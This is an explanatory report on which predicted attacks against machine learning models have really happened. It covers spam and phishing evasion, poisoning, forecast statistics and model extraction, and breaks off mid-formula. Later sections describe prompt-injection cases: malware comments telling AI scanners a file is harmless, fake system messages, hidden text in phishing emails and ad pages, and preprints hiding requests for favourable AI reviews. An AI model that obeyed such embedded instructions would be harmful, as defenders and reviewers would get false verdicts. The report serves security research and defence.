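# Which predicted attacks on machine learning models have happened in practice

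## The forecasts, the attack classes and what counts as coming true

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Machine learning means building software from examples instead of hand-written rules, and it is used in spam filters, fraud detectors, face recognition and chatbots. Researchers have published on attacks since 2004, when the usual target was a spam filter. Academics, companies and government agencies later predicted that attackers would evade models, copy them, corrupt their training data, hide unwanted behaviour in them and extract private records from them. The oldest of these predictions have had about twenty years to come true.

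Checking the forecasts takes some preparation, because writers on the subject often go from describing what an attacker could do to claiming that attackers will do it, and then that they do it all the time. One widely repeated forecast, a percentage from the research firm Gartner, has no clear meaning.

### What a model is and where an attacker can reach it

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In a spam filter the input is an email and the output is a verdict. Nobody types the numbers in by hand. Developers collect examples with the right answers attached, and a training program adjusts the parameters until the model's answers differ as little as possible from the right ones. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write this as a search for the function f*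 with the smallest total error on the training data:

f* = argmin Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each xᵢ is a training example, such as an old email, and yᵢ is the right answer for it. The term ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the right one, Σ adds up these errors over all the examples, and "argmin" picks the f that makes this sum smallest. When training ends, the developers save the parameters in a file and run the model on new inputs. An attacker can reach such a system through the training data, the saved file, the inputs or the outputs.

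In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input x, without changing the model f, so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, a spammer rewords an advertisement so that the filter lets it pass. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example or adversarial sample.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The attacker adds chosen material to the training data, supplying some of the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the formula, to change what the model learns. For example, an author who gets friends to post hundreds of false ratings on a bookshop's website is poisoning the recommendation model that learns from those ratings.

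A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a threat list by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the example of an attacker who adds pictures with a certain pattern, labelled "policeman", to a surveillance camera's training data. A man with that pattern on his T-shirt can then carry a gun past the camera without setting off an alarm. The model works normally on everyone else, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the fault. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) treats backdoors as a variant of poisoning. Many are, but an attacker can also plant one without touching the training data, by replacing a sound model file with a doctored one.

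In model extraction, the attacker copies a model, or part of what it can do, using only the model's answers to queries. For example, a firm could submit details of thousands of houses to a rival's price-estimating website and train its own estimator on those details and the prices returned. Model extraction is closely related to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a standard technique, but it leads to disputes when the other model's owner forbids it.

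Attacks on private data also use the model's outputs, but to learn about its training examples. In membership inference, the attacker works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If a clinic trained the model only on records of patients with HIV, an insurer who learns that a man's record was included also learns that he has HIV. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce text or images from its training data, such as a stranger's telephone number.

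Barreno and colleagues made the main distinction in this field, between "causative" attacks, which influence training, and "exploratory" attacks, which probe the finished system. They also distinguished attackers by aim. Some want a harmful input to get through, while others want the system to make so many mistakes that its owner switches it off. The second kind of attack can succeed against a spam filter even if no spam reaches anyone.

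Prompt injection is a further kind of attack, in which an attacker puts text written to be taken as an instruction into material that a language model reads. None of the forecasts from 2006 to 2020 named it.

### What the forecasters wrote

In March 2006, the Berkeley group around Barreno presented a paper whose central claim is that "machine learning algorithms themselves can be a target of attack by a malicious adversary". The group posed the rest as questions, such as whether an adversary can use knowledge of a spam filter to get past it, or degrade an intrusion detector, a program that watches a network for break-ins, until the administrators disable it. They discussed only what an adversary can do, and gave no date, likely culprit or frequency. They were hardly forecasting evasion, since they noted that arms races "have occurred in spam filters" already. They also anticipated the attack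 on private data, writing in a single sentence that someone who knows where a model draws the line between what it accepts and what it rejects may be able to infer confidential facts about the training set.

They went furthest on poisoning, where they calculated what an attack would cost in one deliberately simple case. Their detector flags anything too far from the average of past data and keeps retraining on whatever it has accepted. The attacker knows everything about it, supplies all the new data and wants to drag the average across a distance of D times the detector's radius. If the detector started with N honest examples, he needs at least

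N(eᴰ − 1)

examples of his own. Against 1,000 honest examples that comes to about 1,700 for a shift of one radius and about 6,400 for two. On those terms poisoning is possible and rather expensive.

Two years later the same group found a case where poisoning was much easier. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an adversary with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. The two results do not conflict, because making a filter useless is a different goal from making it accept a chosen item. But they make it hard to give a single estimate of the effort poisoning takes, and a forecast based on one demonstration depends on the conditions of that demonstration.

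By 2020 forecasters had turned to businesses and their worries. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Microsoft staff, report interviews with 28 organisations. They went through a list of eleven attacks and asked each organisation, "Which attack would affect your org the most?" Poisoning came top with ten votes and model stealing followed with six. Adversarial examples got two, although spammers had been evading learned filters for well over a decade. (The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, although each could pick only one attack.)

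This ranking came from a question about damage, so an organisation could rank an attack highly without expecting to face it, but people have since cited the ranking as if it described a threat. One security analyst told the interviewers that phishing and ordinary malware were the real concern and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first partly because of the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users turned abusive in 2016 and that one financial technology company mentioned by name. The sample leaned heavily towards security-conscious fields such as finance, health care and government, and it included no startups. Most of the organisations worked in the United States or Europe. Few had physical products such as cars or drones, which may be why nobody voted for adversarial examples in the physical world.

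Kumar and colleagues give two different counts of the organisations that lacked the right tools to secure their models. In their introduction they write that it was 25 of the 28, which is the figure others have repeated. Further on they count 22, with three organisations that did secure their systems and three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer.

ENISA's list, published in December 2020, has 74 entries, some of them repeated. It includes all five attack classes, the doctored model file, the broad category of natural disasters, and "vendor lock-in", or dependence on a single supplier, which ENISA concedes may not be a cybersecurity threat. ENISA names criminals, insiders, states, terrorists, activists, unskilled hackers and business competitors as possible attackers, and says in a footnote that the order does not rank them by likelihood. The list is useful to an engineer who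 wants to overlook nothing, but it can hardly fail as a forecast because it has no dates and leaves almost nothing out.

In one place ENISA refers to actual rather than possible attacks, mentioning "reported cases of malicious attacks" on AI systems. The three footnotes to that sentence cite an article on deepfakes, an article on altered road signs that can fool a model, and a research page about attacks on medical machine learning. None of the three describes a hostile act against someone's working model. Deepfakes use AI to deceive people, and the road signs and the medical work came from researchers.

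### Thirty per cent of what?

Only one of the early forecasts had both a number and a deadline. On 21 October 2019, Gartner (2019) included AI security in its ten strategic technology trends for 2020. In its e-book, *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), Gartner predicted that through 2022, 30% of all AI cyberattacks would use "training-data poisoning, AI model theft or adversarial samples" against AI-powered systems.

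Gartner chose a narrow set of techniques. It omitted backdoors and the recovery of private data, though both appear in the lists that followed within just over a year.

| Attack class | Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Gartner, 2019 | Kumar and colleagues, February 2020 | ENISA, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Getting spam past a filter | "Adversarial samples" | 2 votes | Adversarial examples |
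| Data poisoning | "Causative" attacks | "Training-data poisoning" | 10 votes | Data poisoning |
| Backdoor | Not named | Not named | 4 votes | Backdoors in data and models |
| Model extraction | Probing to map what a model accepts | "AI model theft" | 6 votes | Loss of model confidentiality |
| Private data | Inferring facts about the training set | Not named | 3 votes for membership inference, 4 for model inversion (reconstructing data from a model's answers) | Learning whether data was in the training set |

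Gartner's forecast is a percentage of "AI cyberattacks", which can mean attacks *on* AI systems, attacks made *with* AI, or both. The end of the forecast sentence suggests attacks on AI, but the rest of the page suggests attacks made with it. A box beside the forecast, headed "How attackers are using AI", is about phishing emails that imitate a victim's mother. The software company BMC, which quotes the forecast on its blog, defines AI cyberattacks as attacks launched on AI systems, but this is BMC's interpretation. Gartner's page has no definition, starting figure or method of counting.

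Whether the forecast came true can depend on what "AI cyberattacks" means. Suppose that in one year criminals carry out 100 attacks on AI systems, 30 of them with Gartner's three techniques, and also run 900 phishing campaigns written with AI. The three techniques' share is 30%, exactly as forecast, if the term covers only attacks on AI, but 3% if it also covers attacks that use AI.

The numerator is also poorly defined. "AI model theft" might mean copying a model through its answers, or it might mean breaking into a server and taking the file, which is ordinary data theft. It is also unclear what counts as one attack. Every message that a spammer rewords to pass a learned filter is an adversarial sample in the plain sense of the term. If each message counts, evasion far outnumbers everything else, but if only the cases that victims have made public count, a handful of incidents decides the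 result. "Through 2022" could mean that the 30% applies to the whole period or to each year in it. Gartner may well intend such forecasts to direct managers' attention rather than to be audited, but then the 30% figure adds nothing to the advice.

Others changed the forecast when they repeated it. *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (Hiter, 2021), an article in the trade magazine *CIO Insight*, said Gartner had predicted that 30% of "all cyberattacks" would involve poisoning or another adversarial method by 2022. This version leaves out the word "AI", so it covers every kind of cyberattack, including password theft and ransomware. The same article said there had been a "small handful" of successful real-world adversarial attacks, and the two statements cannot both be close to the truth. *How Common are Adversarial Attacks on AI?* (Dash, 2023), published on the website of the security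 vendor Bosch AIShield in August 2023, eight months after the deadline, quoted the forecast without "Through 2022", which made the expired prediction look current.

VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* also omits the forecast's deadline, and presents the forecast alongside figures from a Gartner survey. In that survey, 41% of organisations reported an AI security incident. Of those incidents, 60% were data compromises by insiders and 27% were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. The 27% figure does not show that the forecast of 30% nearly came true, because an attack on infrastructure can be an ordinary server break-in, and the survey does not count poisoning, model theft or evasion separately.

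A later Gartner article, *How to Make AI Trustworthy* (Moore, 2021), is more careful. It describes poisoning, hostile queries and theft as things that "can", "may" or "could" happen, and gives no percentage.

### Possible, used, common

The claims that an attack is possible, that attackers use it, and that it is common each require different evidence. One working demonstration proves that an attack is possible. Showing that attackers use it requires at least one hostile act against a real system. A prediction that they will use it also needs a date, because without one it can never be proved wrong. A claim that an attack is common needs a count of cases and a denominator.

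By this measure Barreno and colleagues were right almost at once, and their claim was the easiest to get right. Much of the later literature makes similarly safe claims. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, covers what NIST calls the "most widely studied and effective" attacks, but neither criterion measures how often criminals use them. When NIST presented an earlier edition, the co-author Alina Oprea said that most of the attacks were "fairly easy to mount" and that poisoning might need only a few dozen training samples. That is a serious reason for concern about what could happen, but it only describes how difficult the attacks are, and many easy attacks go unused because attackers can earn more in other ways.

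Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), the post that introduced the attack catalogue now called MITRE ATLAS, is the clearest example of describing possible attacks as common. Microsoft reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years but gave no count. The specific developments it cited from 2020 were the first entry for a machine learning component in the public register of software flaws and a warning notice from a security institute. Both concern weaknesses that someone found, which attackers may not have used. Just over two years later, Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) told customers that such attacks "are not common today", though likely to become so. Different teams may have meant different things, and without a count in the 2020 post we can't tell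 whether anything had changed in between.

### Grades of evidence, and three questions for each case

Reports of attacks vary in quality as much as the forecasts do. A confirmed incident is a hostile act against a system in use, where outsiders can inspect the evidence or more than one party has independently reported the act. A single-source incident is a hostile act that only one party has reported, without publishing its evidence. Such a report may be accurate, and the victim is often the only one who could know, but readers cannot check it. A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out on their own system or a real product to show that it works. The SpamBayes result is a demonstration, however badly the attack damaged the filter.

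"No public case" means that nobody has found hostile use in the public record, which does not prove that none occurred. The lack of a public case is better evidence that an attack hasn't happened when the attack is easy to notice, as when spam evades a filter and lands in somebody's inbox. Membership inference is harder to notice because it can look like a series of ordinary queries, which the people whose records are at stake never see. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly had no means of detecting attacks on models. They also listed as an open question whether an investigator should examine the model file, the queries, the training data or something else after an attack.

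Each case then raises three questions: did it happen, who did it, and did it achieve anything?

Whether a failure counts as an attack depends partly on intent, because models also fail without an attacker. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about attacks they had encountered, two described image-recognition errors that sent autonomous vehicles onto dangerous paths, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another recalled something like poisoning, in which a badly configured filter led to one family of malware filling so much of the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one.

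It is hard to identify who is behind any computer crime. Investigators of ordinary break-ins compare the tools, infrastructure and habits involved with those of known groups, but Kumar and colleagues thought it was unclear how these methods would apply to attacks on models. The effect of an attack is also hard to measure, and Barreno and colleagues listed measuring attacks as an open problem in 2006. Measuring the effect requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the attack, and few owners keep an untouched copy running for comparison.

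An invented case shows how the answers can differ. An online marketplace runs a model that hides fraudulent listings, and retrains it every Sunday on reports from shoppers. One Friday night, 4,000 new accounts report the same 300 honest sellers in identical words. The marketplace publishes its logs, and two university groups check them. Both groups agree that a script wrote the reports and that the reports went into Sunday's training data, which makes this a confirmed incident of data poisoning.

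Nobody knows who was behind the attack. The accounts came from a rental service that keeps no records, and a rival seller and a student would have left the same traces. The effect is also uncertain. The model hid 2.3% of honest listings in the following week, up from 2.0%, but the marketplace had also tightened its fraud rules on the Monday and had already deleted the old model.

The grade depends on both the attack and what people did with the evidence. If the marketplace had announced the attack in a blog post without sharing the logs, it would be a single-source incident. If one of the university groups had created the accounts as a test, it would be a demonstration, even if half the honest sellers had disappeared from the site. If nobody had looked at the logs, there would be no public case, even though the 4,000 accounts and the retrained model would be the same.

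## Evasion of spam filters, malware scanners and other automated checks

In the early 2000s, mail providers began to replace hand-written spam rules with filters that learned from examples, and spammers soon changed their messages to evade the new filters. The first papers on this kind of evasion, published in 2004 and 2005, described attacks that were already happening.

### Good words, then pictures of words

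A typical filter of that time gave every word a weight, according to how much more often the word turned up in spam than in honest mail, and added up the weights of the words in a message:

score = Σ log( P(w | spam) / P(w | honest) )

A simple spam filter can weight each word by comparing the share of spam messages that contain it with the share of honest messages that do. Words typical of spam raise a message's score, and words typical of honest mail lower it. Suppose a loan advertisement scores 6 and the filter blocks anything above 0. In a good-word attack, the spammer adds twenty words from an ordinary office email, each with a weight of −0.35. The score falls to −1 and the message gets through with the advertisement intact.

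Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated the contest as a game. Their spammer pays for every change, since added words and clumsy synonyms make an advertisement less persuasive, and looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get the message through. The filter's owner expects this and adjusts the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how cheap the changes were. Without any feedback from the filter, a spammer could get half of the blocked messages through by adding 150 words or fewer. If he could test messages against the filter first, 30 words were enough. These experiments were demonstrations, but of a trick that spammers already used every day. (If the filter later trains on such messages, the added words can also spoil it, which is poisoning.)

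Around 2006 and 2007, many spammers moved their advertisements, often tips to buy worthless shares, from text into images, leaving filters only a few lines of harmless text to score. Filter makers responded with optical character recognition, which reads the text in an image. Spammers then tilted the letters, speckled the background and made every copy slightly different. Image spam faded as filters improved and spammers tried other formats, such as PDF attachments.

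Spam evasion is the best-confirmed attack on machine learning, because anyone with an old mailbox can inspect the evidence. It must have worked some of the time, or spammers would have stopped. It is harder to say how much of their income came from beating filters and how much came from people whose mail had no decent filter.

### Changes of bounded size

Research then moved away from the spammers. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks could mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to see. The field was almost ten years old, but this result is what made it popular, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues recount in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (2022). The usual definition of such an adversarial example has two conditions:

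‖δ‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original image, δ is the change, f is the model, the bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the limit on that size. If the limit is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, for example, no pixel may become more than 8 steps lighter or darker. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, while later researchers mostly fixed the limit and looked for any change within it. They find one using the gradient, which lists how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output.

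Thousands of papers followed, and many warned that criminals would attack real systems in this way. The warning assumes that attackers try to minimize the quantity in the formula, which is the distance between two lists of numbers. A larger distance does not in itself hurt a fraudster. The spammer in the 2004 game also looked for a minimal change that would alter the verdict, but he measured it by the harm to his sales.

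A phishing page only has to persuade a hurried person to type in a password, and many people will do so even when the logo is blurred or missing. The phisher can therefore make changes that are very large by the formula's measure. Changing even a few bytes in the working part of a malware program can break it, but its author can add any amount of junk that never runs. Often there is no original x, because the attacker writes a new message that doesn't have to resemble an old one.

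The formula also leaves out the rest of the system around the model. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe four layers in Facebook's defences against spam, which check whether a script is doing the posting, whether the account gained its access honestly, whether it behaves like ordinary accounts, and finally whether the content breaks the rules. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't know which layer stopped it. If he sends thousands of test posts in quick succession to find out, the first layer will detect the script.

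Few researchers were working under such conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Just over half of the papers considered evasion, and 63% tested on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and a fifth ran experiments on a real system.

### A hundred phishing pages

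To find out what attackers do instead, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the records of a leading security company's commercial phishing detector. The detector analyzed images of web pages, using separate classifiers for elements such as logos and login forms, and scored how likely each page was to be phishing. It blocked or allowed the clear cases automatically and sent the uncertain ones to human analysts.

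The search covered July 2022 and the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. That month the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed screenshots of the uncertain pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, which took 4,600 screenshots. The detector had been uncertain about the pages they discarded for reasons other than attempted evasion, such as a logo that was not in its training data. The researchers then examined the 100 pages closely and counted the tricks used in them.

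| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used several tricks. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Most of the common tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, as the image spammers did fifteen years earlier. None of them requires any knowledge of the model, including its gradient.

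The study does not prove that real attackers never use optimised changes, though it is often cited as proof. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain, because a blur chosen by guesswork may look the same as one produced by a calculation. They say the only sure way to tell would be to ask the attacker.

The sample is also limited to evasion that partly worked, because the detector had marked all 100 pages as uncertain and referred them for review. An adversarial example that received a confident verdict of "harmless" would not have been among the pages the researchers searched. The sample is still informative, because an attacker who computes gradients will presumably have failures too, and some of those should have been among the pages searched.

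Even the crude tricks were uncommon. If the unread half of the pile was like the half they read, the whole pile held about 200 such pages, from a month in which the detector processed hundreds of thousands. A search of more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, returned only two for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest whose conditions were much more favorable to a mathematical attack. Contestants had six weeks to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked on screen, and they could see each detector's score. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to start by copying the detectors, but when they saw how few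 queries the leading team was using, they relied on their knowledge of how to write web pages instead. The team with nearly 10,000 queries had probably automated its attack. It came last of the four under the rules but may well have spent the least human effort, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

Like Hiter, Apruzzese and colleagues leave out the word "AI" when they quote Gartner's forecast. In the forecast's final year, they had to read 4,600 screenshots to find 100 possible examples of one of Gartner's three techniques.

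### The well-known bypasses

In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, announced a way to bypass Cylance's malware scanner, which used machine learning. They had noticed that the scanner was much less likely to flag files from a certain computer game. When they attached text from the game to known malware, the scanner classified most of the samples they tried as harmless. This was another good-word attack, applied to programs instead of emails. Cylance acknowledged the weakness and issued a fix. The bypass was a demonstration, and there is no public case of a criminal using it.

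The Proofpoint bypass of the same year came closer to what the academic papers had predicted. Proofpoint's email protection product wrote its model's scores into the headers of the emails it checked. Two researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, collected the scores and trained a copy of the model on them. They used the copy to work out which emails would score well, and got malicious messages past the live system. This was the software flaw that Microsoft cited in its 2020 post, but the bypass was also a demonstration.

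The Proofpoint bypass and a similar exercise against face recognition appear in the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the catalogue now called MITRE ATLAS. In the face recognition case, a team from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, designed a printed patch that made a commercial service misidentify someone as another person the team had chosen. According to the page's introduction, attacks "are being seen in-the-wild", but seven of its eight cases are the work of researchers or red teams, groups that attack a system in its owner's interest. The exception is the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which did not involve evasion.

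Criminals in China defeated a face recognition check without using an adversarial patch. In 2021 Chinese media reported that Shanghai prosecutors had brought a case against two people who had been impersonating strangers in a government tax system since 2018. The pair bought high-resolution photographs and identity details, turned the photographs into videos in which the faces moved, and submitted the videos in place of a live picture from a phone's camera. They used the stolen identities to set up shell companies and issued false tax invoices with a face value of about 500 million yuan (about $76 million). That figure is often wrongly reported as the amount they earned.

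The public accounts of the fraud all trace back to the prosecutors, so it is strictly a single-source incident, though a criminal case is better evidence than a company's blog post. We know who did it and that it made money. It is the clearest success for evasion on record outside spam and phishing, but the formula does not cover it, because the fraudsters replaced the entire input.

By contrast, researchers have demonstrated adversarial patterns on road signs and clothing many times, but there is no public case of hostile use. They have used a few stickers to stop a model from recognizing stop signs, and have printed patterns on shirts and spectacle frames that hide or disguise the wearer. Investigators would look into a crash at an altered sign, so the lack of known cases is some evidence that attacks on signs haven't happened. It is weaker evidence for clothing, because a camera that fails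 to detect someone leaves no record of the failure. Attackers also have no obvious reason to use either method, since someone who wants to cause a crash can take the sign down and a burglar can wear a mask.

### Malware with a message for the analyst

Security companies now also use language models to sort suspicious files. Software extracts the readable text from a file and passes it to a model, which classifies the file as malicious or harmless. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security research group Cisco Talos, explains that the model receives the analyst's question together with the file's contents and may act on anything in those contents that looks like an instruction. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection to evade detection.

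The oldest example Fetterman gives is FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment telling AI tools that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers. The comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the next 15 months, the same words turned up in nine other scripts from at least four separate sources. FRUITSHELL counts as a confirmed incident because a second party, Google's threat analysts, also reported it in active use. Fetterman traced 84 samples in four families of malware up to July 2026, a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of new malicious files that antivirus laboratories register every day.

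His article also has the best available figure on how often the trick works. In tests, the most effective techniques swung the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, which is a high rate for a comment that takes no effort to write. But the tests covered only the model, and on a victim's network other scanners would also have examined the file. The comment can also give the file away, because it must be in plain text for a model to read it, and a simple search can then find it.

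*In the Wild* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes a program that someone in the Netherlands uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal, a website that runs suspicious files through many scanners. The program, called Skynet, included a passage instructing any AI model to report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the passage. The program was half finished and printed the data it stole to the screen instead of sending it anywhere. Despite the paper's title, nobody has shown that the program was used against anyone, so it is hard to call it an incident of any grade.

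By 2026 groups with links to governments had taken up the idea. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports on a script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads a program that only this group is known to use. It also contains a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon, apparently meant to make an AI scanner stop reading before it reached the harmful code. The hostile use is clear, and the attribution is about as certain as attributions get. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but does not report that the comment stopped one from reading the code.

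*macOS.Gaslight* (SentinelLABS, 2026) describes a Mac spying program that contains 38 fake system messages, including ones about expired sessions and full disks. The messages imitate the format an automated analysis tool would use to pass data to its language model, so that the model might respond as if its session had failed and abandon the analysis. SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, based on links between Apple's detection rules and earlier malware. The conventional scanners on VirusTotal had not detected the file, but the fake messages don't explain this, because those scanners examine code and don't follow instructions in English. SentinelLABS published no test of whether the messages work on a language model.

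Attackers have put similar text into malicious packages in public code libraries. One of these campaigns, Hades, was in the news in June 2026. According to the headline of Ferreira (2026), *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, the scanners did skip the harmful part, but ESET, which cites the campaign for comparison, describes only attempts. In another package that ESET mentions, attackers repeated the same cheerful phrase tens of thousands of times, hoping to fill the model's working memory before it reached the malicious script.

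### Phishing mail and the return of the good word

Phishing emails have carried hidden text aimed at AI filters since at least September 2025. SC Media reported that the email security company StrongestLayer had found a fake invoice from that month in which invisible text described the message as a routine, low-risk notice. The attachment relied on a Windows flaw from 2022. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. Both were hostile acts, but each finding comes from a single company, and neither report established that the text had changed an AI system's verdict.

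Much of what security companies call prompt injection in email contains no instructions. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, found phishing messages that carried the text of an unrelated newsletter, hidden from the reader. One attacker included an entire romance novel, according to IT Brew. Attackers add this text so that a filter will classify the whole message as harmless despite its malicious content. Lowd and Meek described this kind of attack. Sublime Security says a lot of harmless text might change a filter's verdict when the other warning signs are weak. Its own product flagged the newsletter message.

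A vendor's examples are likely to be messages that its product caught. If hidden text helped another message get through, the company may never learn of it. These reports are therefore good evidence that attackers are trying the technique, but they don't reliably show how often it succeeds.

They can also be wrong about what the attacker was doing. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a phishing email, also caught by Sublime's product, with a block of text at the bottom that looks like data about a person's open browser tabs. Scholten and Filar interpret the text as an attempt to confuse an AI scanner, though they allow that parts of it could have been a tracking code or a marker for some other program. The text ends with a statement that its reader ignores embedded instructions, which is odd if the attacker was trying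 to instruct the scanner. Scholten and Filar see this statement as a further layer of manipulation, but the attacker may have pasted in leftover text from an AI tool by accident.

The largest campaign in this group also tried to evade filters without giving instructions to an AI. Microsoft (2026) had set up a search for emails containing a type of invisible character that researchers had used to hide instructions from people while leaving them readable to a model. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Analysts opened a sample and found offers of business loans. The senders had put the invisible characters inside words such as "funding", so that a filter looking for the word would miss it and a learned filter would break it into unfamiliar pieces. Spammers have split words with other invisible characters for years, and these senders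 seem to have picked up a new one from research on AI security.

The campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February. The senders used the invisible characters on weekdays for about three months and then mostly stopped, though they kept sending the loan offers. Microsoft states that checks that did not depend on the characters, such as sender reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages, so the trick could have helped fewer than 24,000 messages on the busiest day. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service the senders abused, tested the characters on its own moderation system and got the same verdicts with and without them. The evasion was hostile and very large, but there is little sign that it achieved much.

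This fits the view of Steve Wilson, a security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs. He sees signs that attackers are experimenting with hidden instructions and that people are selling tools for doing so, but no evidence yet of routine, large-scale use in email.

### Advertisements and manuscripts

Automated checks also determine which advertisements people see. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer treat the advertisement as having already passed its checks. Some were in invisible type, others in code or in several languages, and the page's author had numbered them in the source code.

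In its fuller report of March 2026, Unit 42 called this scam page the first real-world bypass of AI advertisement review, but said a few paragraphs later that it knew of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in actual use. The page was a real scam and its author was clearly trying to get past a model, but "bypass" describes only that aim. Unit 42 was the only party to report the case. It published the page's address and parts of its code, so outsiders could check the attempt, though not its effect.

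Unit 42 also sorted the hidden instructions it found on the web by purpose. The largest group, at 28.6%, was only meant to make a model produce nonsense, for example by asking for a recipe. Attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5% according to the text and 5.5% according to the chart. The higher figure is probably right, because with the lower one the chart adds up to only 95.5%. Unit 42 gives no total, so the number of attempts can't be calculated from either figure.

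In 2026, Google searched a public archive of web pages for prompt injections. Most of what it found was teaching material, such as research papers and security articles that quote an injection to explain it, so a simple count of suspicious phrases would have greatly overstated the number of attacks. Google did find some real attempts. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, its researchers write that they saw no significant amounts of advanced attacks, and conclude that attackers had not yet put the published research to use at scale. The passage is about stealing data, and the search left out social media, so it provides little evidence about advertisement review.

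In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, papers posted online before formal review, contained hidden instructions telling AI models to review them favourably. The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. They had put the instructions in white or tiny text so that human reviewers would miss them but a chatbot would still read them. One author called the practice inappropriate and said he would withdraw his paper. Another defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who used chatbots against the rules.

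His defence is hard to accept where the hidden text asked for praise, since an instruction that did the author no good would have worked just as well as a trap. This is still the best-documented case of its kind, because the manuscripts were public and named their authors, so anyone could check who had done it. Reviews are mostly confidential, however, so outsiders cannot tell whether a chatbot ever read any of the 17 papers, or whether a favourable review would have been favourable without the hidden text.

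## Copying a model by querying it: what research predicted

The researchers who copied Proofpoint's email filter in 2019 only wanted to get messages past it. A rival security company that wanted to sell a copy would have needed a different kind. Copying the filter for either purpose would count as model extraction, and arguments about whether somebody "stole" a model often don't distinguish between the two.

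### Three things a thief might want

The most ambitious attack aims to recover the model's exact parameters. With them, the attacker could run the model without paying for it, alter it, and look for weaknesses unobserved. But queries alone cannot recover the exact parameters of many networks, as *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains. In a common type of network, doubling the parameters that feed into a unit and halving those that lead out of it changes none of the outputs, so queries cannot reveal which version the owner has.

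A perfect copy of a model gives the same output as the original for every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues made such copies of small two-layer networks, but they also constructed networks of width 3k and proved that copying them takes on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values each input can have. For ordinary digital images p is 256, so a network only 30 units wide could need about 10²⁴ queries. This is a worst case, and most real models are presumably easier to copy.

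Other thieves only care about the answers. If f is the original model, f̂ the copy and y the right answer to an input x, they can aim for either of two things:

fidelity = P( f̂(x) = f(x) )

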